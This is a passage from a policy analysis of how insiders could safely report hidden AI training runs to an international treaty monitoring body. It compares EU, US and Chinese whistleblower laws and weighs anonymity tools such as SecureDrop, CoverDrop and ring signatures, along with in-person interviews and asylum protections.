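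The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about the safety and security of models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Anyone can see that a summary is missing, so the Office didn't need a whistleblower to identify these companies. It is not public whether a whistleblower's report prompted any of the safety requests.

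The Office will also need technical staff to check reports about advanced models. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The Office's deadlines are reasonable for a report of a missing risk assessment but slow for a report of a hidden training run. Such a run might last little more than three weeks, and the Office can take almost that long to decide whether the case falls within its remit.

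A secret government project could fall outside both the EU AI Act and the protection for people who report breaches of it. The Act mainly regulates AI that companies put on the European market, and it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU Whistleblower Directive, which provides the protection, also excludes national security matters. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the Directive on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, add that it is unclear whether the law would protect someone who reported risks from a model that a company used only internally.

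The Office also has two routes for complaints, and neither accepts anonymous ones. Any person or organisation can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but it covers only certain AI systems and excludes the duties of general-purpose model developers. The other route lets companies that build products on someone else's model complain about its developer. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps the personal data from these complaints for ten years after it closes the file, and that the accused developer can access the file to defend itself. A small company may hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on if the supplier could read the complaint.

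### Legal protection, before and after August 2026

For its first eight months, the tool offered confidentiality but no guaranteed legal protection. The Directive did not explicitly cover breaches of the AI Act until 2 August 2026. Until then, the Commission warned users that the law would not protect them from retaliation if they broke a non-disclosure agreement to make a report.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative argued that the Directive already applied, because it covered product safety law and the AI Act is a product safety law. That may be right, but an engineer who relied on this argument would have put her job at considerable risk. Someone whose report also concerned privacy or consumer protection had a stronger case, since the Directive already covered those subjects.

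Now that the Directive applies, an employer may not dismiss, demote or harass someone for reporting a breach of the Act. If she is fired and sues, the company must prove that her report was not the reason. She is protected even if she was wrong about the breach, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe what she reported. But her protection depends on how her country has written the Directive into national law, and Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report that found shortcomings in several member states.

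These rights depend on the law that governs the working relationship, not on citizenship. An American employed in Berlin has them, as does someone working abroad under an EU employment contract. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract can send a report through the tool, but the Office cannot protect her from retaliation, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI*.

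The Initiative suggests that she might get protection from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if her information showed that the company had misled its shareholders. She would have to follow a separate procedure and should talk to a lawyer first. This would be little help to someone reporting a hidden training run, which could violate a treaty without misleading any shareholder. Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so the people with the most to report to the AI Office generally have only its confidentiality to protect them.

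### California, New York and the federal bill

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks. Under its whistleblower rules, employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents may report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. When SB 53 was still a bill, Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* described such a risk as one likely to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The final law kept those figures.

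These rules don't cover the electricians who wire data centres or the managers who order the chips, although they may be more likely than safety researchers to notice an undeclared site. A general California law protects any employee who reports a breach of law to a government agency, but it may not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

Under California's SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an internal process that accepts anonymous reports and gives the sender monthly updates. The law does not require the attorney general to offer a similar process. Blueprint for Free Speech says the law falls short of the European standard, and argues that channels outside the company should be anonymous and have staff who understand the technical issues.

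A covered employee can sue a company that punishes her for reporting. If she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have punished her anyway. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation of the safety rules.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, went further. On 17 September 2026, she urged workers to tell her office about dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct by companies developing AI (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her appeal extended beyond safety staff. Workers can file confidential complaints through a secure portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*.

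Her office has had an anonymous portal since 2019. Users reach it with Tor, software that hides where a connection comes from. Each user receives a code for exchanging further messages with the office (Lowenstein Sandler, 2019). It is unclear whether the AI appeal directs workers to the same portal.

New York Attorney General Letitia James can use the state's data security law, the federal computer hacking law and her general civil powers to act on a report. From 1 January 2027 she can also enforce the RAISE Act, which will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents. On 17 November 2026 she announced a unit to lead this work, but it was still hiring lawyers later that month, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). New York's labour law protects employees and individual contractors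 who report what they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give workers similar rights across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. It was still pending in early November 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

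The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. Workers could not waive these rights in an employment agreement. Reports would go to existing federal agencies, Congress or the employer's own managers, as the bill would not create a new reporting channel.

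### China

China has no publicly known channel for AI insiders comparable to the European tool, but it does have more general routes. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let users of a service report violations to the authorities. Its Cybersecurity Law allows anyone to report conduct that endangers network security and requires the agency that receives the report to keep the informant's details confidential. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for systems to protect insiders who expose serious violations.

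None of these measures is specifically for the staff of AI developers, and all of them send reports to Chinese authorities. They might help an engineer expose a company that was hiding something from the Chinese government, but if the government was running the project, her report would go to the violator.

### How the channels compare

| Channel | Who may report | Anonymous reports and replies | Legal protection | What the recipient can do |
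|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office tool | Anyone with a professional connection to a provider | Yes, through a secure inbox | Whistleblower Directive since August 2026, if EU law governs the working relationship | Demand information, evaluate models, impose fines |
| California, SB 53 | Protects staff who handle critical safety risks | Required inside large companies, not at the attorney general's office | Right to sue over retaliation | Seek civil penalties |
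| New York attorney general | Workers with knowledge of dangerous or unlawful conduct | Yes in the 2019 portal; unclear for the AI appeal | State labour law | Investigate and sue; enforce the RAISE Act from 2027 |
| Federal bill (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | No new channel | Complaint to the Labor Department, then federal court | Depends on the agency |
| China, general rules | Users of AI services; anyone, on network security | No dedicated channel for AI insiders | Duty to keep informants' details confidential | Depends on the agency |

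None of these authorities has published figures on how many AI insiders have come forward. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish yearly summaries of reports made under SB 53. AI CERTs, a certification company, says public dashboards showing submission counts and investigation outcomes are being considered for the European tool. The IAEA needed few tips to find hidden nuclear sites, so even a handful of reports could be valuable to a monitoring body, but it would be hard to tell from so few cases whether a channel was working.

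### What "interoperable" would require

Article X of the MIRI draft calls for member states to have domestic channels that are "interoperable" with the monitoring body's own. Suppose an engineer in Paris discovers that her employer helped install 1,000 H100s at an undeclared site in another country. She knows about the AI Office's reporting tool, so she uses it.

An engineer's report would need to make sense to the monitoring body's analyst, but existing laws set higher compute thresholds than the body might enforce. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess that risk. SB 53 applies above 10^26 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so a developer could use several times the compute they would allow without triggering the safety duties in either law. If the domestic reporting form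 covers only violations of existing law, the engineer may think she has nothing to report.

A common format should therefore ask for facts, including the location and number of the chips, when she learned of them, and whether she saw them herself or heard about them from a colleague. Her name and contact details would go in a separate file. Each report would also need a case number that stayed with it from one authority to the next. Without one, if she wrote to both the AI Office and New York, the analyst might mistake two versions of her account for reports from two informants who agreed.

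The AI Office would then need permission to forward the report, and its present channels have different rules on this. The complaints tool requires the complainant's consent before a referral, whereas PPC Land found that the privacy statement for companies building on others' models allows transfers where "legally permissible".

A treaty could require authorities to ask for consent when someone submits a report. If the Office asked later through the inbox, the report would wait until the engineer next logged in, which might be after the training run had finished. She could agree immediately to forwarding the facts and decide separately whether to share her name. But if only five people knew about the chips, the facts alone may identify her, so she should be able to see and edit the version that leaves the Office.

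Koivula and Koch note that some national authorities in the EU don't accept anonymous reports, so a member state could reject one that the AI Office refers to it. A treaty would have to require every domestic channel to accept anonymous reports. It should also let the monitoring body write directly to the informant's inbox, because if the body's questions pass through a government, officials there learn what it is investigating.

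None of this helps if the engineer suspects her own government. The Directive already allows someone who reasonably suspects collusion between the authorities and the violator to go public without reporting to the authorities first. A treaty could similarly let her report directly to the monitoring body, without having to explain herself to anyone in her own country.

SB 53 and the federal bill list who a worker can safely report to, and an international body is not on either list. SB 53 might not protect a Californian who broke a non-disclosure agreement to contact the body. To make such reports safe, member states would have to amend their laws to add the body as a recipient.

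States would also need to add an exception to their secrecy laws. Otherwise, a government could make reporting a crime by classifying the project. Few governments would accept an exception that let any official with a security clearance decide which secrets to disclose. A narrower exception might cover the location of chips and the size of training runs but leave out model designs and military uses. It would be easier to negotiate, but an official would still rely on a court in her own country to agree that she had stayed within it.

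A dishonest authority could also accept a report and never forward it. If the monitoring body issued the case numbers itself, the engineer could use hers to ask the body whether her report had arrived. But by then the authority would have read it and could already be looking for whoever wrote it.

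## How an informant can reach the body without being identified

An informant who distrusts her own government will want to write to the monitoring body directly, but her employer or her government may be watching when she sends the report. Whether they can identify her depends partly on the channel she uses and partly on how many other people could have written the same report.

### What the informant is up against

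Suppose an engineer works on a training run that breaks the agreement, and she has a file showing where the chips are. Her employer can log every document she opens, prints or copies on her work laptop. The building's badge readers and cameras record where she goes. A private company usually can't tap her personal phone or follow her home, but if the government runs the project, it can do both.

*CoverDrop* (Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues, 2022) lists what a senior civil servant who leaks against a government should expect. The government can record all traffic to and from a newspaper and its potential sources. It can serve warrants on cloud companies, seize phones and servers, and put spying apps on phones. The list leaves out spyware that takes over a whole phone and captures what someone types before any app encrypts it. A state hiding a treaty violation might well use such spyware,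 and it could also follow the engineer or search her home.

An informant could use an encrypted messaging app such as Signal, or a website she reaches through Tor, like the New York attorney general's portal. She could also use an app in which every user sends decoy messages, or talk to the monitoring body's staff in person at their office. Each channel fails against different kinds of surveillance.

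| What the adversary does | Encrypted app | Tor site | App with decoys | Visit to the body's office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records internet traffic | Can't read the messages but may work out whom she contacted | Sees that she uses Tor | Sees an ordinary user of the app | Sees nothing |
| Seizes her phone once | May find the conversation | May find the Tor software | Can't tell whether she sent a message | Finds nothing |
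| Takes over her phone with spyware | Reads everything | Reads everything | Reads everything | Learns nothing if she leaves the phone outside |
| Films or follows her | May see her screen | May see her screen | May see her screen | Sees that she went |
| Checks who opened the leaked file | Finds her on the list | Finds her on the list | Finds her on the list | Finds her on the list |

No channel helps with the last row, because the log records something she did before she sent anything.

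### Submission sites reached through Tor

Tor passes a connection through a chain of relays, usually three, and each relay receives only the addresses of the machines directly before and after it. SecureDrop, which many newspapers use, runs on Tor. The engineer would install the Tor Browser, open the submission site and upload her file. The site would give her a code name made of random words. Staff would download the file, carry it on a USB stick to a computer that never connects to the internet, and decrypt it there. They would leave any questions on the site, and she could log in with her code name to read them. GlobaLeaks, a similar open-source system, gives each informant a numerical receipt instead of a code name.

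The recipient gets the file and learns when it arrived, but doesn't learn the informant's name or internet address. Someone watching her connection can't see which site she visited but can usually see that she used Tor.

Downloading the Tor software may be enough to expose the engineer. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues imagine a leak that could only have come from one of 67 civil servants. Investigators check which of them downloaded Tor, and if only one did, they have a suspect without decrypting anything. The engineer would be safer using Tor on a borrowed computer far from work, provided that she left her phone at home and nobody followed her. In China, where the authorities block ordinary Tor connections, she would need a disguised entry point called a bridge, and would have to explain it if anyone found it.

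SecureDrop is also slow. Journalists told Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues that the manual handling delays messages by about a day. At The Guardian, reporters can't open the system themselves, so a small technical team passes messages back and forth. If an analyst asks five questions one at a time and waits two days for each answer, she needs ten days, which is about half the length of a three-week hidden training run.

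Many sources never reach a secure system. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues checked 24 news organisations and found only 12 that offered any encrypted means of contact. Sources therefore tend to write first through ordinary channels and move to something safer once the story looks serious. By then the first message is on record, and an eavesdropper may infer from the move that the conversation has become important. A monitoring body would do better to publish one secure address and refuse to discuss anything elsewhere.

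### Hiding among the readers of a newspaper

The Guardian has used a system called CoverDrop in its mobile app since April 2025. Every copy of the app sends decoy messages, so the phone of a reader who contacts a journalist looks, to someone watching the network, like the phone of one who only checks the football scores. Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *CoverDrop White Paper*, describe how a real message travels:

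1. The source types a short text. The app compresses it into 512 bytes, which usually leaves room for more than 800 characters.
2. The app encrypts the text so that only the journalist can read it, then adds an outer layer that only The Guardian's server can remove.
3. The result takes the place of a decoy in a queue of eight messages on her phone.
4. A few minutes after she leaves the app, it sends the first two messages in the queue. Every reader's app does the same, and all the messages have the same length.
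5. The server removes the outer layers, discards the decoys, shuffles the real messages and publishes them in a batch of fixed size.
6. The journalists' computers download the whole batch and try to open every message in it. Each journalist's key works only on messages meant for that journalist.

Replies travel back in batches that every reader's app downloads.

The journalist receives the text and a key for replying to it, but no name or phone number. An observer learns that the source reads The Guardian on her phone. The server can tell real messages from decoys but can't read them. A government that had recorded the traffic and then stole the server's keys could work out which phones had sent real messages, so the source has to trust The Guardian to guard the keys and not to misuse them. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that a future version could pass messages through servers at several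 news organisations, so that she would need to trust each one less.

If the police seize the informant's phone, they find an encrypted file that is the same size on every reader's phone. On most devices, three random words unlock it. There are about 470 billion possible combinations, and a security chip in the phone limits guesses to roughly one a second, so trying them all would take more than 14,000 years.

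The University of Cambridge, which helped design the system, announced that it leaves no trace of its use on the phone. This is true if the police copy the phone once, but if they copy it twice, they may be able to compare the copies and see that the file has changed in a way that decoys can't explain. Hugenroth and colleagues assume that a user whose phone was taken would notice and then reset it, but she might not notice if a search team copied it while she slept. They concede that the system gives only limited protection against spyware that records the screen. 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report*, an audit for The Guardian, also lists several medium-severity faults in the software, including one that let an attacker block messages by misdirecting the phone's internet look-ups.

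A monitoring body couldn't simply copy the system, because few people would install a treaty agency's app and those who did would attract attention. It would have to put the feature inside something people already use. *Express* (2019), which describes another messaging system for sources, suggests that large websites could run a script that makes their visitors' browsers send decoys. One big organisation could supply enough cover for all the others.

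The number of users who could be the informant is also much smaller than the total. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues counted more than five million installations of the Guardian's app on Android phones alone, but if only two of the 200 people on a secret project have it, an investigator has only two people to question. The body would need an app that is popular in the country it is watching, and a government that planned to cheat could ban the app or order its engineers to delete it.

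CoverDrop carries only text, which matters less for a treaty body than for a newspaper. "About 1,000 H100s, third floor of the old textile warehouse, running since 4 May" fits into 800 characters and is enough to request an inspection. To send documents as proof, the engineer would have to use the post or a site like SecureDrop and accept their risks.

### Proving membership without giving a name

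An anonymous message about a warehouse could come from an engineer who works there or from a prankster. A ring signature lets the sender prove that she belongs to a named group without revealing which member she is.

Every member of the group needs a pair of keys. The private key is a secret number x, and the public key is y = g^x, calculated in a number system where nobody can feasibly work back from y to x. In one common design, a signature on a message m from a group of n people consists of a starting number c₁ and one number s for each member. The recipient goes round the group, calculating each new value of c from the one before:

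cᵢ₊₁ = H(m, g^sᵢ × yᵢ^cᵢ)

H is a hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can control the output. The recipient accepts the signature if the last value, cₙ₊₁, equals c₁, which closes the chain into a ring.

The signer picks a random number u and uses H(m, g^u) as the value of c that follows her own place. She then goes round the others, choosing their values of s at random, until she gets back to her own place. To close the ring she needs s = u − xc, where x is her private key and c is the value for her own place. Only someone with a private key from the group can do this step. Her own s looks as random as the rest, so the recipient can't tell where she closed the ring.

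*Crypto-Book* (2014) describes Crypto-Drop, a version of its system designed for leaks. The source signs a document on behalf of a group she chooses and submits it through SecureDrop. The journalist sees that somebody in the group signed it and can also look at earlier submissions under the same code name. The signature does not hide the connection, so someone watching the network learns the same as with SecureDrop alone.

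A valid signature doesn't show that the report is true, or even that a member of the group chose to sign it, because someone may have stolen a member's key. The engineer's colleagues also need public keys before she can hide among them. A treaty could require AI developers to issue keys to all their technical staff, but a developer that kept copies of the private keys could forge reports from its own employees and discredit the channel.

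Some ring signatures include a tag that reveals when the same member has signed twice. This would stop one employee from posing as 20. But in common designs, anyone who has a member's private key can work out that member's tag and compare it with the one on the report. If an employer had all 200 private keys and got hold of the signed report, it could find the author in seconds. Staff should therefore generate their own keys and give the employer only the public keys.

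### Visiting the monitoring body in person

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp, Oliver Marks, Miles Brundage and Lennart Heim, argues against internet tools for people under close surveillance. It points out that Tor and similar tools were not designed for people with a camera over their desk or a hidden back door in their computer. The paper, which has not been through formal peer review, proposes that employees talk to the monitoring body face to face, in a building that the body has secured itself.

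An engineer who visited the monitoring body on her own initiative would give herself away. The proposal would therefore require the inspected party to send relevant employees on brief, regular visits, perhaps to an office near their own. Every visit would last the same time, whether the employee disclosed a secret data centre or had nothing to report. Employees would have to leave their phones outside, because otherwise an employer could order them to record their visits.

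The engineer may not know that her project is illegal, since her managers could have told her that they had declared it. Baker and his co-authors suggest letting her check her employer's declarations about her work, which the employer would load onto a computer in the secured office. She would read them with a representative of each side in the room, but neither could see her screen or keyboard. If the declaration lists 300 chips and she installed 1,000, she can tell the body.

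Companies will worry that foreign inspectors could use these conversations to collect trade secrets. The paper therefore proposes that both sides agree in advance what an employee may disclose. An employee could describe a suspected violation and tell the body where to look, but could share models, data or code only through technology that keeps them confidential. The two sides could also agree on which questions the body may ask, so that employees could tell their employer if an interviewer pressed them for more.

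An employer might send impostors, or leave out anyone it doesn't trust. The body could compare the visitors with the staff who appear in publications and on social media, test whether they know what someone in their job should know, and check that the number of people in each role looks normal. An impostor could also use the visit to report the deception.

The number of interviewers needed depends on the size of the workforce. If 200 people each visit for half an hour a month, the interviews take 100 hours, which one interviewer could manage. The paper describes it as impractical to send everyone from a company as large as the chip maker TSMC or Amazon's cloud business, which have around 100,000 employees each. Interviewing 100,000 people once a year would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 full-time interviewers, which a well-funded agency could afford. But a training run can finish in three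 weeks, so a yearly visit could come long after it ended, and monthly visits would take more than 300 interviewers. Baker and his co-authors would invite mainly the most relevant staff, and they accept that Tor may be adequate for people whom nobody is watching closely.

A more serious problem is that the visits would miss the staff of secret projects, because an employer can send its staff only if the monitoring body knows that the employer exists. The body could partly make up for this by inviting individuals. Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, and would monitor where they are employed. An expert who stopped turning up, or who had a vague new job in a remote province, would be worth asking about. But the draft also says that the researcher's home state may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, and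 an engineer is very unlikely to report her government's secret project in front of one of its officials.

A visit also makes her less anonymous, since the interviewer sees her face and probably knows her name. Her report is then confidential rather than anonymous, and she has to rely on the body not to leak it.

### How many people could have sent it?

The engineer's safety depends on her anonymity set, the group of people who, as far as an observer can tell, could have sent the report. Suppose 200 people knew about the training run and 40 of them had opened the leaked file. Visits to the monitoring body are voluntary, and 30 of the 200 went that month. The employer compares the two lists and finds six names on both, which shrinks her anonymity set to six people.

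| What the employer knows | People who could have sent the report |
|---|---|
| Someone on the project sent it | 200 |
| The sender had opened the file | 40 |
| The sender had also visited the body that month | 6 |
| The sender had opened the file, and all 200 had to visit | 40 |

If everyone has to visit, the employer can't use the list of visitors to narrow the set of possible informants, which goes back up to 40. The visits can't enlarge it further, because the employer can still use the file log to rule out the other 160.

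Voluntary visits get more dangerous for the informant each time she goes. If 30 people chosen roughly at random go each month, each of the other five suspects has a 15 per cent chance of going again the next month, so on average fewer than one of them will. If the body receives a second report after her second visit, she may be the only suspect who visited before both reports.

Being one of six people who could have sent the report may protect an informant less than it seems to. If she has argued with her manager about the project, the employer may think her three times as likely to have sent it as any of the others. The employer would then put the chance that it was her at three in eight, or 37.5 per cent, instead of one in six. An employer that doesn't care about fairness can also punish all six.

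Investigators have used this kind of elimination to identify a source. Reality Winner, an American contractor, went to prison for mailing a classified report to the news site The Intercept in 2017. Creases in a copy that the journalists showed to the government suggested that someone had printed it. Logs showed that six people had printed the report and that, of those six, only Winner had emailed The Intercept from her work computer, apparently about a podcast.

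### When the report gives its author away

Winner sent the document by ordinary post, but a more secure channel would not have kept her off the list of people who had printed it. The content of a report can identify its author no matter how she sends it. An employer may give each member of staff a slightly different version of a memo, so that any quotation from it points to one person. Printers can add tiny dots that encode the machine and the time of printing, and a photograph may contain the phone's location. Even a typed message may mention a detail that only a few people knew, such as a delivery date.

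*Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) found that newspapers' guides for sources concentrate on what makes a good tip and which channels to use. They don't properly explain how to digitize paper evidence safely or how information can leak indirectly. None of them appeared to help a source work out her anonymity set or enlarge it.

A monitoring body could give informants better advice on its submission page, before they write anything. It could tell the engineer to count the people who know each fact and leave out facts that only a few know. In the example, all 200 people on the project may know the building's location, while only 40 have opened the file. If she sends only the address, the file's access log won't help her employer identify her. She could also describe the file in her own words instead of attaching it or, if the run will last long enough, wait until more people have read it.

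Each of these precautions makes the report harder to check. An intelligence service faces the same problem when it blurs a photograph, but it has trained staff to decide which details are safe to reveal. The engineer has to decide alone, and she may not know who else has seen a document or whether her copy carries a hidden mark.

### How few people may know

A secret project's best defence against informants is to involve very few people. This limits the number who could report it and makes it easier to identify whoever does.

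Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. They quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who put the number of people he would trust to develop a leading model with a huge budget at "sub-150". Their broader groups include about 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences and around a million employees of the main hardware companies. These are people a secret project might recruit, and far fewer would know about any particular project.

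Lists of contributors to published models give a better idea of that number. Baker and his co-authors counted 287 people on OpenAI's list for GPT-4, 529 on Meta's for Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's for Gemini. Scher and colleagues counted 199 authors for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The lists probably leave out many people who would notice something, such as data-centre builders and suppliers' staff. But they come from companies that had no reason to keep their teams small, and a run just above the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP would be much smaller than the one that produced GPT-4.

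The type of violation matters as well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that an undeclared data centre needs builders, guards, maintenance staff, chip and power suppliers, and someone to pay the bills. Hiding it more thoroughly can mean telling more people. A government that put its data centre under the sea to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one. Defeating monitoring devices on the chips would probably require specialists in hardware security. One academic told Baker and his co-authors that the United States has only 100 to 200 such specialists, counting graduate students. The body could plausibly get to know most of them.

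Secret research on better training methods needs far fewer people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study which found that researchers had developed around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s. A few colleagues with one server could do such work. The same paper guesses that criminalising this research would cut the effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Applied to 5,000 technical staff, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 people worldwide, spread over an unknown number of projects.

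The fewer people who know, the less likely it is that any of them will report. As an invented example, if each person has a 1 per cent chance of reporting and decides independently, the chance of at least one report is 87 per cent for a group of 200, 18 per cent for a group of 20 and 5 per cent for a group of five. The real decline is probably steeper, because a small project can choose its members for loyalty and each of them knows how easy she would be to identify.

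Researchers disagree about how well informants would work against a determined state. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, even against well-resourced governments. Baker and his co-authors call the effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Their caution seems right for small research projects, but Scher and Thiergart's optimism seems more plausible for a hidden data centre with hundreds of builders and suppliers.

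Automation will probably shrink the group further. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that once AI systems can do this work, a secret project will need computing power but hardly any human experts. People would still have to order the project, build the data centre and replace broken parts, so the best potential informant might be an electrician, who can tell the body where the chips are but not what they are used for.

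AI systems might do some of the reporting themselves. Baker and his co-authors mention that developers could be required to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A party violating the agreement could remove or skip this training, but a person would have to do that, and that person might reveal it. Scher and Thiergart think that, with a few years of work, developers could probably make AI systems with 2024-level abilities refuse to break international agreements, but that this may be extremely difficult with much more capable systems. A government that controls the computers could also cut the system off from the outside world.

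### The price of anonymity

Any measure that hides the engineer from the monitoring body, as well as from her employer and government, makes the analyst's job harder. Reporters at The Guardian told Hugenroth and colleagues that sources who first write anonymously seldom stay completely anonymous to the journalist. If a source makes claims about her company, the reporter may need to confirm that she works there, and so may the body's analyst.

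The informant may also not answer follow-up questions. She may have lost her code name, decided that logging in is too risky, or been imprisoned, and the analyst can't tell which. A good first message therefore matters more than it would from someone the analyst could phone. The Guardian's staff complained of messages in which senders claimed to have a major corruption story but gave no details, or assumed the reader knew what they were talking about. CoverDrop now prompts users for context and shows examples of useful messages. The monitoring body's form could do the same, and warn informants that an answer few people could give may identify them.

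Anonymity also makes it easy to lie in bulk. A government that wanted to hide one true report could send thousands of false ones, and use a language model to make each look different. If an analyst spends an hour on each, 5,000 reports would take her almost three years of full-time work. Rewards might also tempt employees to invent accusations. Baker and his co-authors suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the allegation, which would discourage people who lie for profit but not a government that lies to waste the body's time.

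Ring signatures with tags would help an analyst sort the reports. She could read those from known groups of AI staff first and see when one member had sent several. She shouldn't ignore the rest, because an informant such as an electrician won't have a key. Required visits are harder to flood, since each one takes a person's time, and they let the interviewer ask follow-up questions immediately.

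The informant can also give up her anonymity in stages. CoverDrop hides her from anyone watching the network whether or not she tells the journalist who she is. She could start with the address of the building, see whether the body asks sensible questions, and give her name later if she is reassured. If she never does, the analyst can ask her something easy to check that many people on the project would know, such as the day the power failed. A correct answer would suggest that she has access to the site, or knows someone who does, though the analyst would still have to judge whether the rest of the report was true.

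## Protecting informants when the state itself may retaliate

The retaliation an engineer risks by reporting a hidden training run depends largely on who was running it. A company can fire her, sue her and warn other companies not to hire her. A government can also charge her with revealing state secrets or with treason, cancel her passport and interrogate her parents.

Employment law deals mainly with retaliation by the company. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a strong statute for AI insiders. An informant who lost her job would get double back pay and compensation for lost shares. The law would presume that any punishment within 90 days of her report was retaliation, and the managers responsible could face criminal charges. These protections require a court willing to rule against the employer, and a court in a country with a secret military AI project is unlikely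 to order the defence ministry to compensate her. The paper also recommends immunity from prosecution for protected disclosures, which would help her more, but the government she had reported would be the one granting it.

Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or IAEA safeguards protects an informant from her own government, so she has only the protection her country's law provides. Their draft agreement tries to give informants stronger protection.

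### What the MIRI draft promises

Besides dismissal, the draft's ban on retaliation in *Article X* covers imprisonment, physical violence, restrictions on movement and "civil or criminal actions". Read literally, this would stop a member state from prosecuting for treason anyone who had reported a violation in good faith. But the police, prosecutors and judges who would have to obey the ban work for a state that is already breaking the agreement. In some countries, including Britain, a treaty also has no force in court until parliament passes a law to apply it, so a state could join without changing its secrecy laws. The monitoring body could at least require each member to amend those laws before the agreement takes effect. A determined government would ignore the amended law, but an informant's lawyer could cite it.

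The draft also voids any contract term that forbids a report to the body. This promise is easier to enforce, because a company needs a court to enforce a non-disclosure agreement, and courts in other member states could refuse. It would protect a foreign supplier's engineer quite well, but would do less for someone on a state project, whose duty of secrecy usually comes from a statute as well as a contract.

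Relatives and close associates get the same protection as the informant if they helped her or are at risk because of what she did. But the state that must protect them also has a reason to hurt them. It could do so without imprisoning anyone, for example by refusing her brother a promotion or a passport, and nobody abroad could easily prove why. The body could ask her who might be at risk and have its staff ask to meet those people on later visits. These requests might deter the worst treatment, but they would also reveal to the government whom she cares about.

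Another country can grant an informant asylum without the violating state's consent. The draft requires members to offer asylum or humanitarian protection to informants and their families, but Scher and colleagues doubt that existing refugee law would be enough. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as religion or political opinion. A government could reply that it wants to try an informant for leaking secrets, as any country would. Scher and colleagues therefore think an amendment or supplementary agreement may be needed to make AI whistleblowing a qualifying reason.

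The United States has admitted people with valuable secrets before. A 1949 law on the CIA let the country admit up to 100 defectors a year, with their immediate families, if this served national security or intelligence work. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 offered up to 750 visas to experts in nuclear, chemical, biological and other advanced fields. A treaty body would probably need far fewer places. But these schemes admitted people whom the host country wanted for its own purposes, and by 1992 the Soviet Union had dissolved and could no longer stop its scientists from leaving.

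The United States and China would each probably welcome an engineer who exposed one of the other's projects, but her own government could then portray her as a defector to its main rival. Neutral countries might all turn her away to avoid a quarrel with a superpower. The draft gives all members the duty to offer asylum, so each can easily leave her to the others. A treaty could reduce this problem by naming a few host countries in advance.

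To help the engineer get there, the draft requires members to provide safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate secure transit. These documents could replace a passport that her government has cancelled. The United States cancelled Edward Snowden's passport in June 2013, after he leaked documents about its surveillance programmes, and he spent more than five weeks in a Moscow airport before Russia gave him temporary asylum. But the engineer must first get past her own country's border guards, who can refuse to honour a foreign document. The Refugee Convention doesn't help at this stage either, because it defines a refugee as someone who is already outside their country. Safe transit would therefore mostly benefit people who can travel abroad for an ordinary reason, such as a conference or a holiday. A government that is hiding a project may not allow its staff such trips, especially with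 their families.

The draft's last protection is to make mistreating an informant a violation in itself, for which the Executive Council can require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The Council can also recommend "Protective Actions", which may include sabotage or military strikes, but a separate article reserves these for stopping the development of superintelligence, so imprisoning an informant would probably not justify them. The United States and China will hold the Council's first two seats, so an American or Chinese informant's own government would sit on the body that imposes these penalties.

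The Council would also need to know that the prisoner was an informant. If she reported anonymously, her arrest for tax fraud might look like any other arrest. She could guard against this by leaving proof that she wrote the report with someone she trusted, who would send it to the body if she disappeared. A government that tried her openly for revealing an illegal data centre would confirm that the data centre existed, which gives it some reason for restraint, but it could hold the trial in secret instead.

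### Vanunu and Kamel

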